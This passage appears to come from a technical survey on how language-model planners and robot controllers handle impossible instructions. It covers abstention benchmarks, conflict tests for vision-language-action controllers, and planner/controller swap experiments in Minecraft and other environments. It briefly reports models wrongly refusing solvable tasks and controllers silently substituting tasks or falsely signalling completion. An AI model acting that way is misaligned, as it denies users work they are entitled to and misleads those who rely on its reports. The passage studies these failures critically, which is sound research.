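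*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) gave planners an explicit way to decline. It rebuilt Minecraft's crafting screen as a planning test in which the model moves and smelts items by naming inventory slots and quantities. To make a green bed, for instance, the model smelts a cactus into green dye, places the dye and a white bed in the crafting grid, and moves the finished bed into the inventory. The inventory also holds 4, 8 or 16 irrelevant items. Valid actions always succeed, so failures cannot come from a controller.

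The language models are compared with a handwritten planner, which searches the recipes for the shortest sequence from the inventory to the target, then converts that sequence into moves. Of the solvable tasks, Dagan and colleagues kept only those that this planner completed within 30 steps. The language models had up to 80 steps, but a run ended early if they crafted nothing new for 10 steps.

The researchers removed key materials from the inventory in about a fifth of the tasks. In these tasks, the correct response is an action called "impossible", which ends the run. They tested the models on 117 tasks, 20 of them unsolvable.

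Models could also search for recipes. Dagan and colleagues collected pages from the Minecraft Wiki, but in these experiments the search action returned exact recipes from the game's files. The results therefore show the value of a perfect recipe lookup, which is easier to use than a wiki. Success on the solvable tasks was as follows, with each row adding one action to those above it:

| Actions available | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B |
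|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move and smelt | 4% | 11% | 16% | 41% |
| Written reasoning | 6% | 12% | 22% | 37% |
| Recipe search | 30% | 27% | 53% | 38% |
| "Impossible" | 18% | 28% | 55% | 36% |

Recipe search more than doubled the success of all three models without fine-tuning, which fits XENON's evidence that missing rules cause many failures. Fine-tuning on the handwritten planner's solutions helped the small model even more, but the fine-tuned model almost never searched and never declared a task impossible. Its training examples contained only move and smelt actions that led to a finished item, so they included no searches or declarations of impossibility.

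The option to stop saved computation. With it, GPT-4o mini used less than half as many tokens, and its success rate did not fall. But Llama 8B's success rate fell from 30% to 18%, because it often gave up on solvable tasks. In one run, it looked up light grey glazed terracotta and found that it only had to smelt light grey terracotta. It then declared the task impossible for lack of that material, although it had one in its inventory. In another run, it correctly gave up on a diorite wall after finding that the recipe takes six diorite and that it had none.

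### Two errors to balance

A planner can plan the impossible or refuse the possible, and it can avoid either error completely by always giving the same answer. Dagan and colleagues therefore report an F1 score:

F1 = 2C / (2C + G + M)

Here C is the number of unsolvable tasks the model declares impossible, G is the number of solvable tasks it gives up on, and M is the number of unsolvable tasks it misses. A planner that declared all 117 tasks impossible would catch all 20 unsolvable ones but score only 0.29.

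The paper doesn't print both error rates, but it does give the average number of times each model used "impossible". If those averages cover only the solvable tasks, the reading that best fits the paper's other figures, then the F1 scores imply these rates:

| Model | Solvable tasks it gave up on | Unsolvable tasks it recognised (estimate) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 86% | 0.32 |
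| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 88% | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 84% | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

The three models without fine-tuning recognised about the same share of unsolvable tasks. A test with only unsolvable tasks would have ranked GPT-4o mini first and would not have shown that it abandoned nearly half of the solvable ones.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* found the opposite bias. Its agents recognised the problem in only 32 of 360 runs on unsolvable tasks (8.9%), and wrongly declared a task unsolvable in 1 of 1,440 runs on solvable ones. They therefore judged solvability correctly in about 82% of all runs, only slightly better than the 80% they would have scored by never declaring a task unsolvable. When agents acted step by step, about nine in ten of the missed cases ended with an action whose preconditions were not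 met.

### Newer models and robot instructions

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tests newer vision-language models on 6,069 instructions paired with 1,250 photographs, mostly from robot datasets. The planner should respond to each one by declining or asking a question. Some instructions name a missing object, such as a rubber duck. Others require an ability the robot lacks, such as smelling an orange, or contradict themselves, such as handing over a block without touching it. The set also includes vague instructions and requests for something that is already the case.

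| Model | Missing object | Missing ability | Contradictory | All instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 45% | 36% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 18% | 27% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48% | 7% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 32% | 20% | 17% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23% | 9% | 5% | 9% |

These abstention rates don't rise with general ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the oldest Gemini model in the table and did best, while GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions each abstained on 12% to 15% of instructions. More reasoning lowered the rate for GPT-5.4 Mini, from 14% with none to 10% at high effort. HEAL reports a similar result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose CHAIR rate for contradictory scenes fell from 36% to 18% when thinking was turned off.

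Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning leads models to come up with workarounds. GPT-5.4 proposed pushing a cup with a cloth to avoid touching it, and squeezing an object to check whether it was soft, although the robot had no sense of touch. If this explanation is right, the progress in planning that Corrêa and colleagues document won't by itself make planners better at declining impossible tasks. The test doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it can't show whether the pattern holds for the latest models.

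*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) also separates the two abilities in tests of software agents that lack a tool they need. GPT-5.5 didn't have the highest success rate on the original tasks, but it was less likely to continue with infeasible ones. Agents that failed to stop early used two to five times as many tokens.

The prompt affected abstention far more than model size did. By default, Yeke and colleagues asked the models what the robot would do to complete the task and didn't mention declining. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, adding a list of reasons to decline raised abstention from 18% to 91% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and from 15% to 88% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Adding worked examples to the list raised the Gemini model's rate to 94%. These models can evidently recognise most of the problems when told what to look for.

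However, the list closely matches the categories in the test, and the test has no feasible instructions. A robot that refused everything would score 100%, so the improved prompt may have produced either a careful planner or one that gives up as readily as Llama 8B did in Plancraft. *HELP* (2025) describes a more balanced test, with 100 feasible household tasks and 100 infeasible ones. But its infeasible tasks include writing a Python script, which is easier for a household robot's planner to reject than a request for a cup that is missing.

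### Impossibility that only a search reveals

HEAL gives the planner a list of everything in the scene, and Plancraft gives it the full inventory. A planner in a real home has no such list. A mug that is missing from a photograph may be in the cupboard, so looking for it can be more sensible than refusing. Yeke and colleagues count an answer as abstaining if it proposes only to look, but as a failure if it proposes to search and then pick up the object. GPT-5.4 gave 287 answers of the second kind, some of which might be reasonable in a real home.

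*VLN-NF* (2026) requires an agent to go to the part of a building named in its instruction, search for a target there, and report "not found" if the target is absent. An agent that stops too soon may miss an object that is present, while one that searches for too long wastes time. Choosing a time cap for a directive involves a similar trade-off. In *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (2026), a robot gathers visual evidence before it commits to a plan, then proceeds, looks further, or halts. The paper reports that the robot halts appropriately when a required object is absent.

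Sometimes a planner can detect that a task is impossible only after an action fails. In *From Language to Action* (2026), a simulated robot had to put all the objects on a shelf, and many models tried to include a large television. The environment didn't allow this, but the agents detected the problem only when they failed to grab the television. A task can also become impossible partway through, as when a Minecraft character breaks the only nearby iron ore with a wooden pickaxe. A planner that checked feasibility only at the start would keep sending the character to mine iron.

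## Tests of what controllers do with an impossible instruction

When a planner issues an impossible directive, the result depends on the controller. Suppose a robot arm receives "put the mug on the plate" and there is no mug on the table. It could respond in at least six ways:

| Response | What the arm does | Information for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Stays still and returns "there is no mug" | The directive is impossible, and why |
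| Ask | Stays still and returns "did you mean the bowl?" | The same, with a possible replacement |
| Stop | Stays still and returns nothing | None until the directive times out |
| Do something familiar | Puts the bowl on the plate | None, or a false report of success |
| Search without end | Keeps looking for a mug | None until the directive times out |
| Pursue the goal | Reaches for where a mug would usually be, and keeps trying | None until the directive times out |

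A test that checks only whether the mug ended up on the plate gives all six responses the same score, zero.

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) show how much of a controller's activity this score can miss. They tested six VLAs in a LIBERO kitchen where ten tasks are possible, and checked after every step whether the arm had completed any of them. With an empty instruction, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T completed one of the ten tasks in 63% of runs, but completed the scene's designated task in only 6.5%.

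None of the six models held still when the instruction was empty. Jang and colleagues also gave two GR00T versions impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither held still in any of 400 runs. One version completed one of the kitchen's ordinary tasks in 61% of runs, and the other did so in 73%. Only one version was given instructions that named an absent object, and it behaved in much the same way.

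A substitution like this can make a later directive fail. In an example from *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a simulated arm received an instruction about an orange block when the only similar block was red. The controller picked up the red block and put it in a cabinet. The next instruction was to lift the red block from the table, which was no longer possible, and the arm ran until it timed out after 76 seconds.

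### Pairing impossible instructions with valid ones

To find out what controllers do when they fail, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, paired each run that had an impossible instruction with a run that had a valid one. They altered the instructions of 40 LIBERO tasks to make 1,413 conflicts and gave each conflict two prompts, for a total of 2,826 conflict tasks. The conflicts belong to four families:

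- **Instruction-internal.** The instruction makes demands that contradict each other, whatever the scene contains.
- **Object-grounding.** The instruction names an object or destination that isn't there.
- **Spatial-relation.** The objects are present, but the instruction is wrong about where they are.
- **Physical-feasibility.** The objects are present, but the requested action can't be done with them.

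Object-grounding and spatial-relation conflicts resemble contextually infeasible directives. Physical-feasibility conflicts are closer to domain-ignorant or beyond-skill ones.

Hou and colleagues tested eight VLAs from five starting states per task. The two runs in each pair use the same model, underlying task, starting state and prompt. When they study failures, they keep only the pairs in which the valid run succeeded, because a model that failed the valid run might be unable to do the task.

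They compare the two runs using three measures:

- **Target approach** is how much closer the gripper came to the original task's object, as a share of how much closer it came in the valid run. If it came 30 cm closer in the valid run and 24 cm closer in the conflict run, the score is 80%.
- **Trajectory similarity** compares the gripper's two paths, allowing for differences in speed. If the average gap between the paths is g centimetres, the score is exp(−g/10), so a gap of 4.3 cm gives 65%. An early version of the measure covers only the first 20 actions.
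- **Action suppression** is how much smaller the movement commands were than in the valid run. It is 0% if they were no smaller and 100% if the controller commanded no movement.

With the standard prompt, the results were as follows. The last three columns cover only failed conflict runs whose valid counterpart had succeeded:

| Model | Task completed, valid instruction | Original task completed, conflict | Target approach | Early similarity | Action suppression |
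|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 68.7% | 76.1% | 37.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 64.0% | 69.4% | 19.3% |
| π₀ | 93.1% | 57.6% | 68.8% | 74.0% | 13.3% |
| π₀-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 74.1% | 84.5% | 17.8% |
| π₀.₅ | 94.5% | 77.2% | 58.6% | 65.3% | 19.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% | 75.0% | 19.9% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 67.4% | 73.4% | 32.0% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 70.2% | 80.6% | 20.1% |

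The conflicts lowered completion of the original task by 17.3 (π₀.₅) to 56.2 (OpenVLA) percentage points, but six of the eight models still completed it in more than half of the conflict runs.

### Failed persistence

OpenVLA tended to keep attempting the task in the runs it failed, so its low completion rate doesn't show that it often declined. In those runs, the gripper still made 69% of its usual approach to the object, on average, and the movement commands were only 37% smaller. Hou and colleagues call this pattern failed persistence, meaning that the controller pursues an invalid goal and fails instead of stopping.

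On its own, early similarity is weak evidence of persistence. Both runs begin from the same position, so an arm that never moved could score 65% if the arm in the valid run moved steadily, covering about 9 cm in its first 20 actions. But a motionless arm would score 0% on target approach and 100% on action suppression, and the averages are far from both.

The averages also combine very different runs. For every model, at least a quarter of the failed runs had a target approach of about 90% or more, while others departed much further from the usual path. Hou and colleagues don't set a threshold for persistence, so we can't tell from their results what share of failures it accounts for. They also don't measure how much time the failed runs wasted.

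### Results by type of conflict

Averaged over the eight models, the results for all conflict runs were:

| Conflict | Original task completed | Drop from valid instruction (points) | Target approach | Action suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-internal | 70% | 21 | 94% | 11% |
| Object-grounding | 64% | 26 | 92% | 11% |
| Spatial-relation | 51% | 39 | 80% | 12% |
| Physical-feasibility | 47% | 45 | 79% | 13% |

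When an instruction named an absent object, the controllers usually did the familiar task with the object that was there. Contradictory instructions had even less effect on some models. π₀.₅ completed the original task in 93.8% of runs with contradictory instructions and 95.0% of runs with valid ones. Physical and spatial conflicts disrupted the task more, but the movement commands barely shrank in any family, so the larger drops aren't evidence that the controllers deliberately stopped.

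Models differ in which type of conflict they handle better. π₀-FAST completed the original task in 69% of spatial conflicts but only 21% of physical ones, while OpenVLA did slightly worse on spatial conflicts than on physical ones.

Completing the original task can be an acceptable response. Someone who asks for the bowl on the left when the only bowl is on the right probably still wants the bowl. Substituting a task without reporting it is riskier when the instruction comes from a planner, because the planner may go on to write directives for a mug that it wrongly records as being on the plate.

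### Telling controllers to check

For half of the conflict tasks, Hou and colleagues added a prompt telling the model to check the instruction's premises and not to act if it found a conflict. No model changed in the intended direction on all of the movement measures. With the prompt, π₀-FAST's rate of completing the original task under conflict fell by 20.8 points, but its success rate with valid instructions fell by 38.8 points. OpenVLA's rates fell by 5.4 and 20.2 points. The prompt seems to have disrupted these two models' behaviour in general.

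Jang and colleagues got a similar result when they put "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. None of their six models held still, and the success rate of one, SmolVLA, fell from 75.5% to 1.0% on its normal tasks. By contrast, Yeke and colleagues greatly increased a planner's abstention by listing reasons to decline in its prompt. Adding such guidance may therefore work on a planner but not on the controller beneath it.

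### Searching for an absent object

*VLN-NF* requires an agent to search a room and report "not found" if its target is absent. It warns that the agent might instead search indefinitely or settle for a similar object, but its experiments don't measure how often either happens.

A language model wrote the impossible instructions by replacing the target in a real instruction with something plausible but absent. For example, "turn off the exhaust fan" in a laundry room became "sit on the stool". An object detector then checked the room for the new target, and people who checked 5% of the data found errors in fewer than 2% of cases. The main test has 1,436 instructions, half of them possible, in ten buildings that were not in the training data.

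The simplest solution is to add a "not found" action to an existing agent and train it to imitate example searches. An agent called DUET, trained this way, reported "not found" prematurely. According to the paper, this happened because many different search paths are reasonable and the examples contain no explicit signal that a search is complete.

The proposed method, ROAM, divides the work. A trained navigator goes to the room, then a language model chooses where to look next. It receives descriptions of each view, the output of an object detector, and estimates of how much open space lies in each direction. The prompt tells it to explore the whole room before it reports "not found". The main results were:

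| Agent | Reached the right room | Share of the room's objects seen | Right room and right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUET with "not found" | 53.8% | 69.5% | 33.8% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 82.1% | 37.6% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 82.8% | 41.4% |

ROAM searched more thoroughly, but its answers improved less than they appear to in the last column. Among runs that reached the right room, DUET was correct 63% of the time and the two versions of ROAM 64% and 66%. Always giving the same answer would be correct about half the time. GPT-4o gave more correct answers than GPT-3.5, but its searches were more than twice as long.

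ROAM with GPT-3.5 sometimes reported "not found" when the object was there. In 56% of these cases, the agent had failed to reach the right room. A planner that accepted such a report would abandon a feasible directive because of a navigation error.

### Training controllers to refuse

In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA called IVA to answer in words before it moves. If an instruction names something that isn't in the scene, the model should say so and, where possible, suggest an alternative. For example, if told to "close the blue safe" in a scene with a jar, it should reply, "I don't see a safe in the current scene. Do you mean jar?" An absurd request, such as opening an elephant, should end the interaction.

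The training data covered nine simulated tasks, with 800 episodes each. About 20% of the episodes contained absurd requests. Another 65% contained plausible but false ones, which appeared in 10% of the steps.

IVA detected all of the plausible false instructions and an average of 95.6% of the absurd ones across tasks. The comparison model, LLARVA, detected none, which is unsurprising because its training included only valid instructions.

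IVA's success rate on valid tasks was 42.7% and LLARVA's was 38.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. IVA did better on five tasks and worse on three, and both models always failed to close the jar. IVA swept dirt into a dustpan in 88% of trials, compared with 60% for LLARVA, but put money in a safe in 28%, compared with 40%. With only 25 trials per task, the study can't rule out that IVA is worse at some of them.

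The detection scores may also overstate what IVA learned. If "close" and "safe" never appear together in a valid instruction, a model could reject "close the blue safe" from the wording alone. A stronger test would give the same instruction in one scene where it can be carried out and another where it can't.

Song and colleagues' RationalVLA combines a vision-language model with a movement controller. For each instruction, the vision-language model produces either a signal to act, which also guides the controller, or a signal to reject, which stops it. They trained RationalVLA with more than 14,000 impossible or inappropriate instructions. Each test began with one such instruction, followed by five valid tasks with unfamiliar wording.

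RationalVLA completed an average of 2.26 of the five tasks. A similar controller with GPT-4o as a separate filter completed 1.30, and the controller alone, fine-tuned to stay still when it should reject an instruction, completed 0.88.

RationalVLA's lead over the GPT-4o system came mainly from following reworded instructions better, not from better rejection. Without the bad instruction at the start, RationalVLA averaged 2.48 tasks and the GPT-4o system 1.42, so the bad instruction lowered each average by about 9%. On valid tasks with familiar wording, the averages were 3.53 and 3.35, so learning to reject doesn't seem to have made RationalVLA worse at ordinary tasks.

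### Why controllers rarely stop

The likely cause is that demonstrations usually show only instructions the robot carried out, as in the training data for Tang and colleagues' controller. Jang and colleagues point out that some developers also delete the moments when the robot isn't moving, so the controller gets almost no examples of staying still.

Jang and colleagues tested part of this explanation. They fine-tuned GR00T on ordinary demonstrations, but in about 15% of the samples they replaced the instruction with an empty, vague or random one and made holding still the correct action. They trained a comparison model the same way but without the replacements.

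In 1,800 runs with empty, vague or nonsense instructions, the three models that had learned to hold still never completed a task, although the arm often drifted with two of the models. The comparison model completed a task in 60–63% of such runs. But when an instruction named an absent object, the three models always moved, and in 66–70% of runs they completed some other task, about as often as the comparison model (63.5%). They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a task, but not to check whether a task is possible.

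Hsieh and colleagues' results suggest that examples of impossible tasks can fill this gap, but their two models also differed in other parts of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those examples.

A directive can also become impossible or unwanted while the controller is carrying it out. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that were possible but prohibited. Some models that had learned not to switch on a stove left it off when they controlled the task from the start, but switched it on in nearly every run when they took over from another controller partway through. Others left a bottle-placing task unfinished by dropping the bottle.

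Liu and colleagues then trained a model to hold still at every stage of a prohibited task. After a takeover, it completed the task 1.3% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the original model, and it dropped nothing. In two of the three sets of tasks, they repeated the training without the examples of holding still, and the model completed the prohibited task almost every time. This supports the view that controllers need explicit examples of stopping, including in the middle of a movement. But learning to hold still for a particular task doesn't require the model to judge whether a task is possible.

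Controllers may also make too little use of the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a VLA trained on camera images alone had a 44.6% success rate across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that also received instructions. If the scene usually reveals the task, a controller can succeed without learning to use the instruction, and an impossible instruction will then have little effect on what it does.

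This could explain some of the ConflictVLA-Bench results, since most LIBERO collections have only one task for each layout. It doesn't explain the results from Jang and colleagues' kitchen, where ten tasks share a layout. When they gave the two GR00T versions the instruction for a different task, the models completed that task in 92% and 96% of runs. These controllers used the instruction to choose a task, but they still acted when the instruction was impossible.

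Most of these studies use a person's instruction in place of a planner's directive, and the two can fail in different ways. A person may misremember where the mug is, while a planner may leave the stone pickaxe out of its plan and then send "mine iron ore". Checking for absent objects wouldn't catch the planner's mistake, because the ore is present.

These tests also give the controller one instruction and leave it to act. A complete agent, however, may have other ways to end a failed attempt, such as the completion signal in Tang and colleagues' controller or a stall detector in a robot's software. Without such a safeguard, the controller depends on the planner to send only feasible directives. Jang and colleagues note that even a filter that blocks empty instructions would pass everything a planner sends.

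## Experiments that swap the planner or the controller

Researchers can test whether the planner or the controller causes an agent's failures by replacing one and keeping the other. If the agent then fails less often, the replaced part was causing some of the failures.

Swapping the planner or the controller can mislead when both are weak. Suppose the planner produces a workable plan in 60% of runs and the controller can carry out a workable plan in 1%, numbers close to the real ones for a well-known Minecraft agent. If these chances are independent, 0.6% of runs succeed. A perfect planner would raise this to 1% and a perfect controller to 60%, so planning looks almost irrelevant. Yet an agent with the perfect controller would still fail in 40% of runs, all because of its planner.

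### Planners that share a controller

Wang and colleagues called that agent DEPS, for "describe, explain, plan and select". In 2023 they compared it with five other planners on what they counted as 71 Minecraft tasks (their results list 69), from making a plank to obtaining a diamond. They ran each task at least 30 times, starting with an empty inventory and with a limit of 3,000 to 12,000 steps. Every planner used the same learned controller and worked examples.

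DEPS writes each plan as code, and each line names the item, the materials and the tool. After a failure, it describes the situation, explains what went wrong and replans from the current inventory. If the plan offers several directives that the agent could do next, the network that predicts how long each goal will take, called the selector, chooses one. Where μ(g, s) is the predicted number of steps for goal g from state s, the selector gives each candidate the probability

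P(g) = exp(−μ(g, s)) / Σ exp(−μ(g′, s))

where the sum runs over all the candidates, so the goal with the shortest predicted time is the most likely choice. On a savanna, for example, it picks acacia trees over oaks because there are no oaks nearby.

| Planner | How it works | All tasks | Iron-stage tasks | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot planner | Writes one plan | 15.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
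| ProgPrompt | Writes one plan as code | 16.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Chain of thought | Predicts the inventory after each step | 18.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inner Monologue | Chooses one directive at a time, with feedback | 21.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Code as Policies | Writes code that checks the inventory | 25.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| DEPS without the selector | Describes, explains and replans | 39.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
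| DEPS | Adds the selector | 48.6% | 12.6% | 0.6% |

The controller was the same in every row, so the rise from 15.4% to 48.6% is good evidence that planning caused many of the earlier failures. The plain planner used a GPT-3 model and DEPS used Codex, but this difference explains little of the gap, since plain planners using the two models succeeded on 27% and 29% of attempts at the easiest tasks.

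The selector nearly tripled success on iron-stage tasks by choosing closer targets, without correcting any rules. This suggests that many runs with a workable plan had been running out of time. When the agent had four goals that it could pursue in any order, the selector raised success by 32.6 percentage points over a fixed order.

### What replanning recovers

Wang and colleagues also limited how many times DEPS could replan:

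| Task group | No replanning | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | No set limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 28.6% | 50.6% | 68.1% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Simple tools | 37.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Hunting and food | 15.1% | 20.1% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 62.4% |
| Digging down | 15.9% | 17.4% | 48.3% | 50.7% | 53.3% |
| Equipment | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 15.2% | 29.2% |
| Complex tools | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 13.8% |
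| Iron stage | 0.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 12.6% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Even with no set limit on the number of rounds, the model's prompt filled up after seven or eight. Success on basic tasks had stopped improving by the fifth round, while iron-stage tasks gained most of their success after that round.

The diamond row is weak evidence on its own. An agent with a true success rate of 0.6% would have about an 83% probability of failing all 30 runs, so the 0.0% after five rounds could easily be chance. But in the one successful diamond run that the paper prints, the model replanned seven times, which suggests that five rounds were too few.

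In that run, the first plan went straight from a stone pickaxe to the diamond and left out iron. Once the planner had added iron, the later plans were short of cobblestone, a furnace, ingots or sticks. The model wrongly explained one failure by writing that the character had no crafting table, although the inventory listed one. But the new plan named the table as a tool and the step then worked, so feedback can evidently repair a plan even when the model's diagnosis is poor.

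The printed run doesn't show how long each attempt took. The inventory held almost no new material after the attempt to mine a diamond with a stone pickaxe, so the character had probably not dug far. It held 64 stone after the later search for iron ore. The domain-ignorant directive to mine the diamond may therefore have taken less time than a valid one.

Some of the gain from replanning may come from giving the controller another try rather than from better plans. In a smaller ALFWorld experiment, with ten household tasks and five runs each, success was 10% with a single plan, 52% with feedback and replanning, and 76% when the agent also described and explained each failure. Extra tries account for an unknown part of the first increase, but they can't easily account for the second. Every planner failed the task that involved two objects, which Wang and colleagues attribute to missing knowledge.

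The DEPS paper also compares different language models inside DEPS. On basic tasks, the plain planners' success rates ranged from 20% (ChatGPT) to 49% (GPT-4). DEPS narrowed the relative gap, raising them to 70% and 89% respectively. On harder tasks, the DEPS results still differed between models, although the paper describes them as almost identical. On the iron stage, GPT-4 succeeded 16.4% of the time and ChatGPT 5.2%. Part of this gap may come from prompt length, since a model that accepts a longer prompt can replan more often.

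In another swap, a LLaMA 2 model with 70 billion parameters obtained a furnace in 40% of runs, while a 13-billion-parameter version with extra training on Minecraft text obtained one in 70%. The smaller model was arguably no longer a zero-shot planner, but its higher success rate supports the view that missing knowledge of the game limited the larger model's performance.

### Replacing the controller

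DEPS obtained a diamond in 0.6% of runs, but in 60% with an oracle controller, which always carries out a valid directive. Wang and colleagues conclude that the controller was the main bottleneck.

Their tests of the controller on single directives fit this. It mined three iron ore with a stone pickaxe in 16% of 3,000-step attempts, and a diamond with an iron pickaxe in 35% of 12,000-step attempts. With one attempt at each, even a flawless planner would get a diamond only about 6% of the time, before counting the wood, the crafting and the time they take. The controller never mined a diamond with a stone pickaxe, because the game's rules don't allow it.

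The share of failures due to the controller still depends on the order of the repairs. Under the earlier independence assumption, improving the planner gains 0.4 percentage points if it is done before improving the controller, and 40 points if it is done after. The claim that "the controller causes 90% of failures" is therefore unclear unless it specifies what else stays the same.

DEPS also ran in the text-only MC-TextWorld, and in MineRL with STEVE-1 as the controller:

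| Task group | MineDojo, original controller | MineRL, STEVE-1 | MC-TextWorld, no controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 79.8% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Simple tools | 79.5% | 80.3% | 90.0% |
| Hunting and food | 62.4% | 24.3% | 80.0% |
| Digging down | 53.3% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Equipment | 29.2% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Complex tools | 13.8% | 17.2% | 57.1% |
| Iron stage | 12.6% | 16.8% | 69.6% |
| Diamond | 0.6% | 1.8% | 50.0% |

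If the planner performed equally well in MineDojo and MC-TextWorld, the original controller completed about 18% of the workable iron-stage plans and 1% of the workable diamond plans. The planner also made errors, since about 30% of iron-stage runs and half of the diamond runs failed in MC-TextWorld, where every valid directive succeeds.

These comparisons change more than the controller. The three platforms use Minecraft versions 1.11.2, 1.16.5 and 1.19.2, whose items and rules differ, and the planner may be more accurate for one version than another. The sets of tasks may differ too. The iron-stage figure for MC-TextWorld, 69.57%, equals 16 successes out of 23, which doesn't fit the 13 iron-stage tasks in MineDojo with 30 runs each. The experiment with the oracle controller probably better isolates the controller's effect, although it covers only the diamond task.

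A weak controller can also limit what the planner learns. Lee and colleagues' XENON learned fewer correct rules with STEVE-1 as the controller than with scripted skills.

### Seven environments and four planners

In August 2026, Tang and colleagues published a broader set of swaps, using an agent called Instruct-to-Act. They trained one controller for each of seven environments, then paired it with four planners without retraining it. They also ran GPT-4o alone, choosing each low-level action itself, and the controller alone, with no directives:

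| Agent | Atari | Minecraft diamond | Crafter | DeepMind Lab | Overcooked | Pico Park | MindCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and controller | 880 | 9.7 | 13.8 | 71 | 187.4 | 68.9 | 53.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B and controller | 862 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 74 | 187.2 | 63.5 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B and controller | 878 | 11.1 | 13.4 | 77 | 192.3 | 68.4 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o and controller | 891 | 11.7 | 14.1 | 76 | 193.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 |
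| GPT-4o alone | 670 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 56 | 180.4 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| Controller alone | 809 | 8.2 | 12.6 | 67 | 170.2 | 30.7 | 40.0 |

Each environment has its own scoring. The Minecraft score adds up rewards for milestones such as the first log and the first pickaxe, so 11.7 isn't a success rate. DeepMind Lab is a set of three-dimensional mazes. In Overcooked, Pico Park and MindCraft, several agents cook, solve puzzles or build together.

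Removing the controller from the full system, which pairs it with GPT-4o as the planner, reduced performance more than removing the planner did in Atari, Crafter and DeepMind Lab. The reverse was true in Minecraft and the three cooperative games. This makes sense if Atari mostly tests reactions, while cooperative games also require deciding who does what.

Changing the planner mattered most in MindCraft, where scores ranged from 51.6 to 70.2. The differences in Minecraft are harder to trust. When GPT-4o both labelled the training data and planned, the score was 11.7 in the main comparison but 10.0 in another test of what looks like the same pairing. That difference of 1.7 is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst planners.

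The planners are also old for a paper from 2026. GPT-4o and LLaVA 1.6 date from 2024, and Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL from 2025. The results may understate what a newer one would add.

### How well the controller followed directives

Tang and colleagues tested the controllers on 200 new directives from each of three planners in Minecraft, Pico Park and Atari. The controllers completed between 86% and 97% of them. One of the researchers judged every case from a video. GPT-5.5's verdicts matched 93.2% of those judgements, but Tang and colleagues describe this as a sanity check and no substitute for several human judges.

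In Minecraft, the controller was judged to have completed 95% to 97% of directives. A controller can't complete an impossible directive, so if the judgements are right, at most about 5% of the Minecraft directives in this test were impossible. Other researchers have found rule-breaking plans more often, and the kind of directive may explain the difference. About 83% of the agent's Minecraft directives describe one immediate action, such as swimming across a river towards some trees. A planner that chooses one small action at a time from the current screen has fewer chances to break a rule than one that writes a 13-step plan in advance.

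The researchers also examined 100 stretches of failed play in Overcooked. In 96, two agents received nearly the same assignment, and in 3, a controller failed to follow its directive. So coordination between planners seems to have been a larger problem than the controllers in this game.

But a duplicated assignment isn't an infeasible directive, since two cooks can both fetch an onion and sometimes should. The paper's definition of a planning failure includes unmet preconditions, such as serving soup before anyone has made it, but the paper gives no separate count of them. It also doesn't report how often duplicates occurred in successful play. If they were common there too, they may not have caused the failures.

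### When the stop signal never comes

The planner in Instruct-to-Act normally waits for the controller's completion signal before it sends a new directive. In the paper's pseudocode, this signal is the only trigger, but the prompt also lets the planner revise the plan early.

Suppose the planner sends "mine iron ore" at step 4,000, when the character has only a wooden pickaxe. The controller's training included no examples of giving up, so if the signal works as intended, it stays low. Under the pseudocode, the directive then remains in force until the episode limit of 18,000 steps, using up 14,000 steps. Under the prompt, the planner can end the directive sooner, but only if it detects the problem from the images, because it receives no report of failure.

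The controller could also falsely report completion, because the ore still breaks and the screen may look much as it does after successful mining. The planner could then move on to smelting iron that the character doesn't have. That would save time on this directive but leave the mistake hidden until a later step fails.

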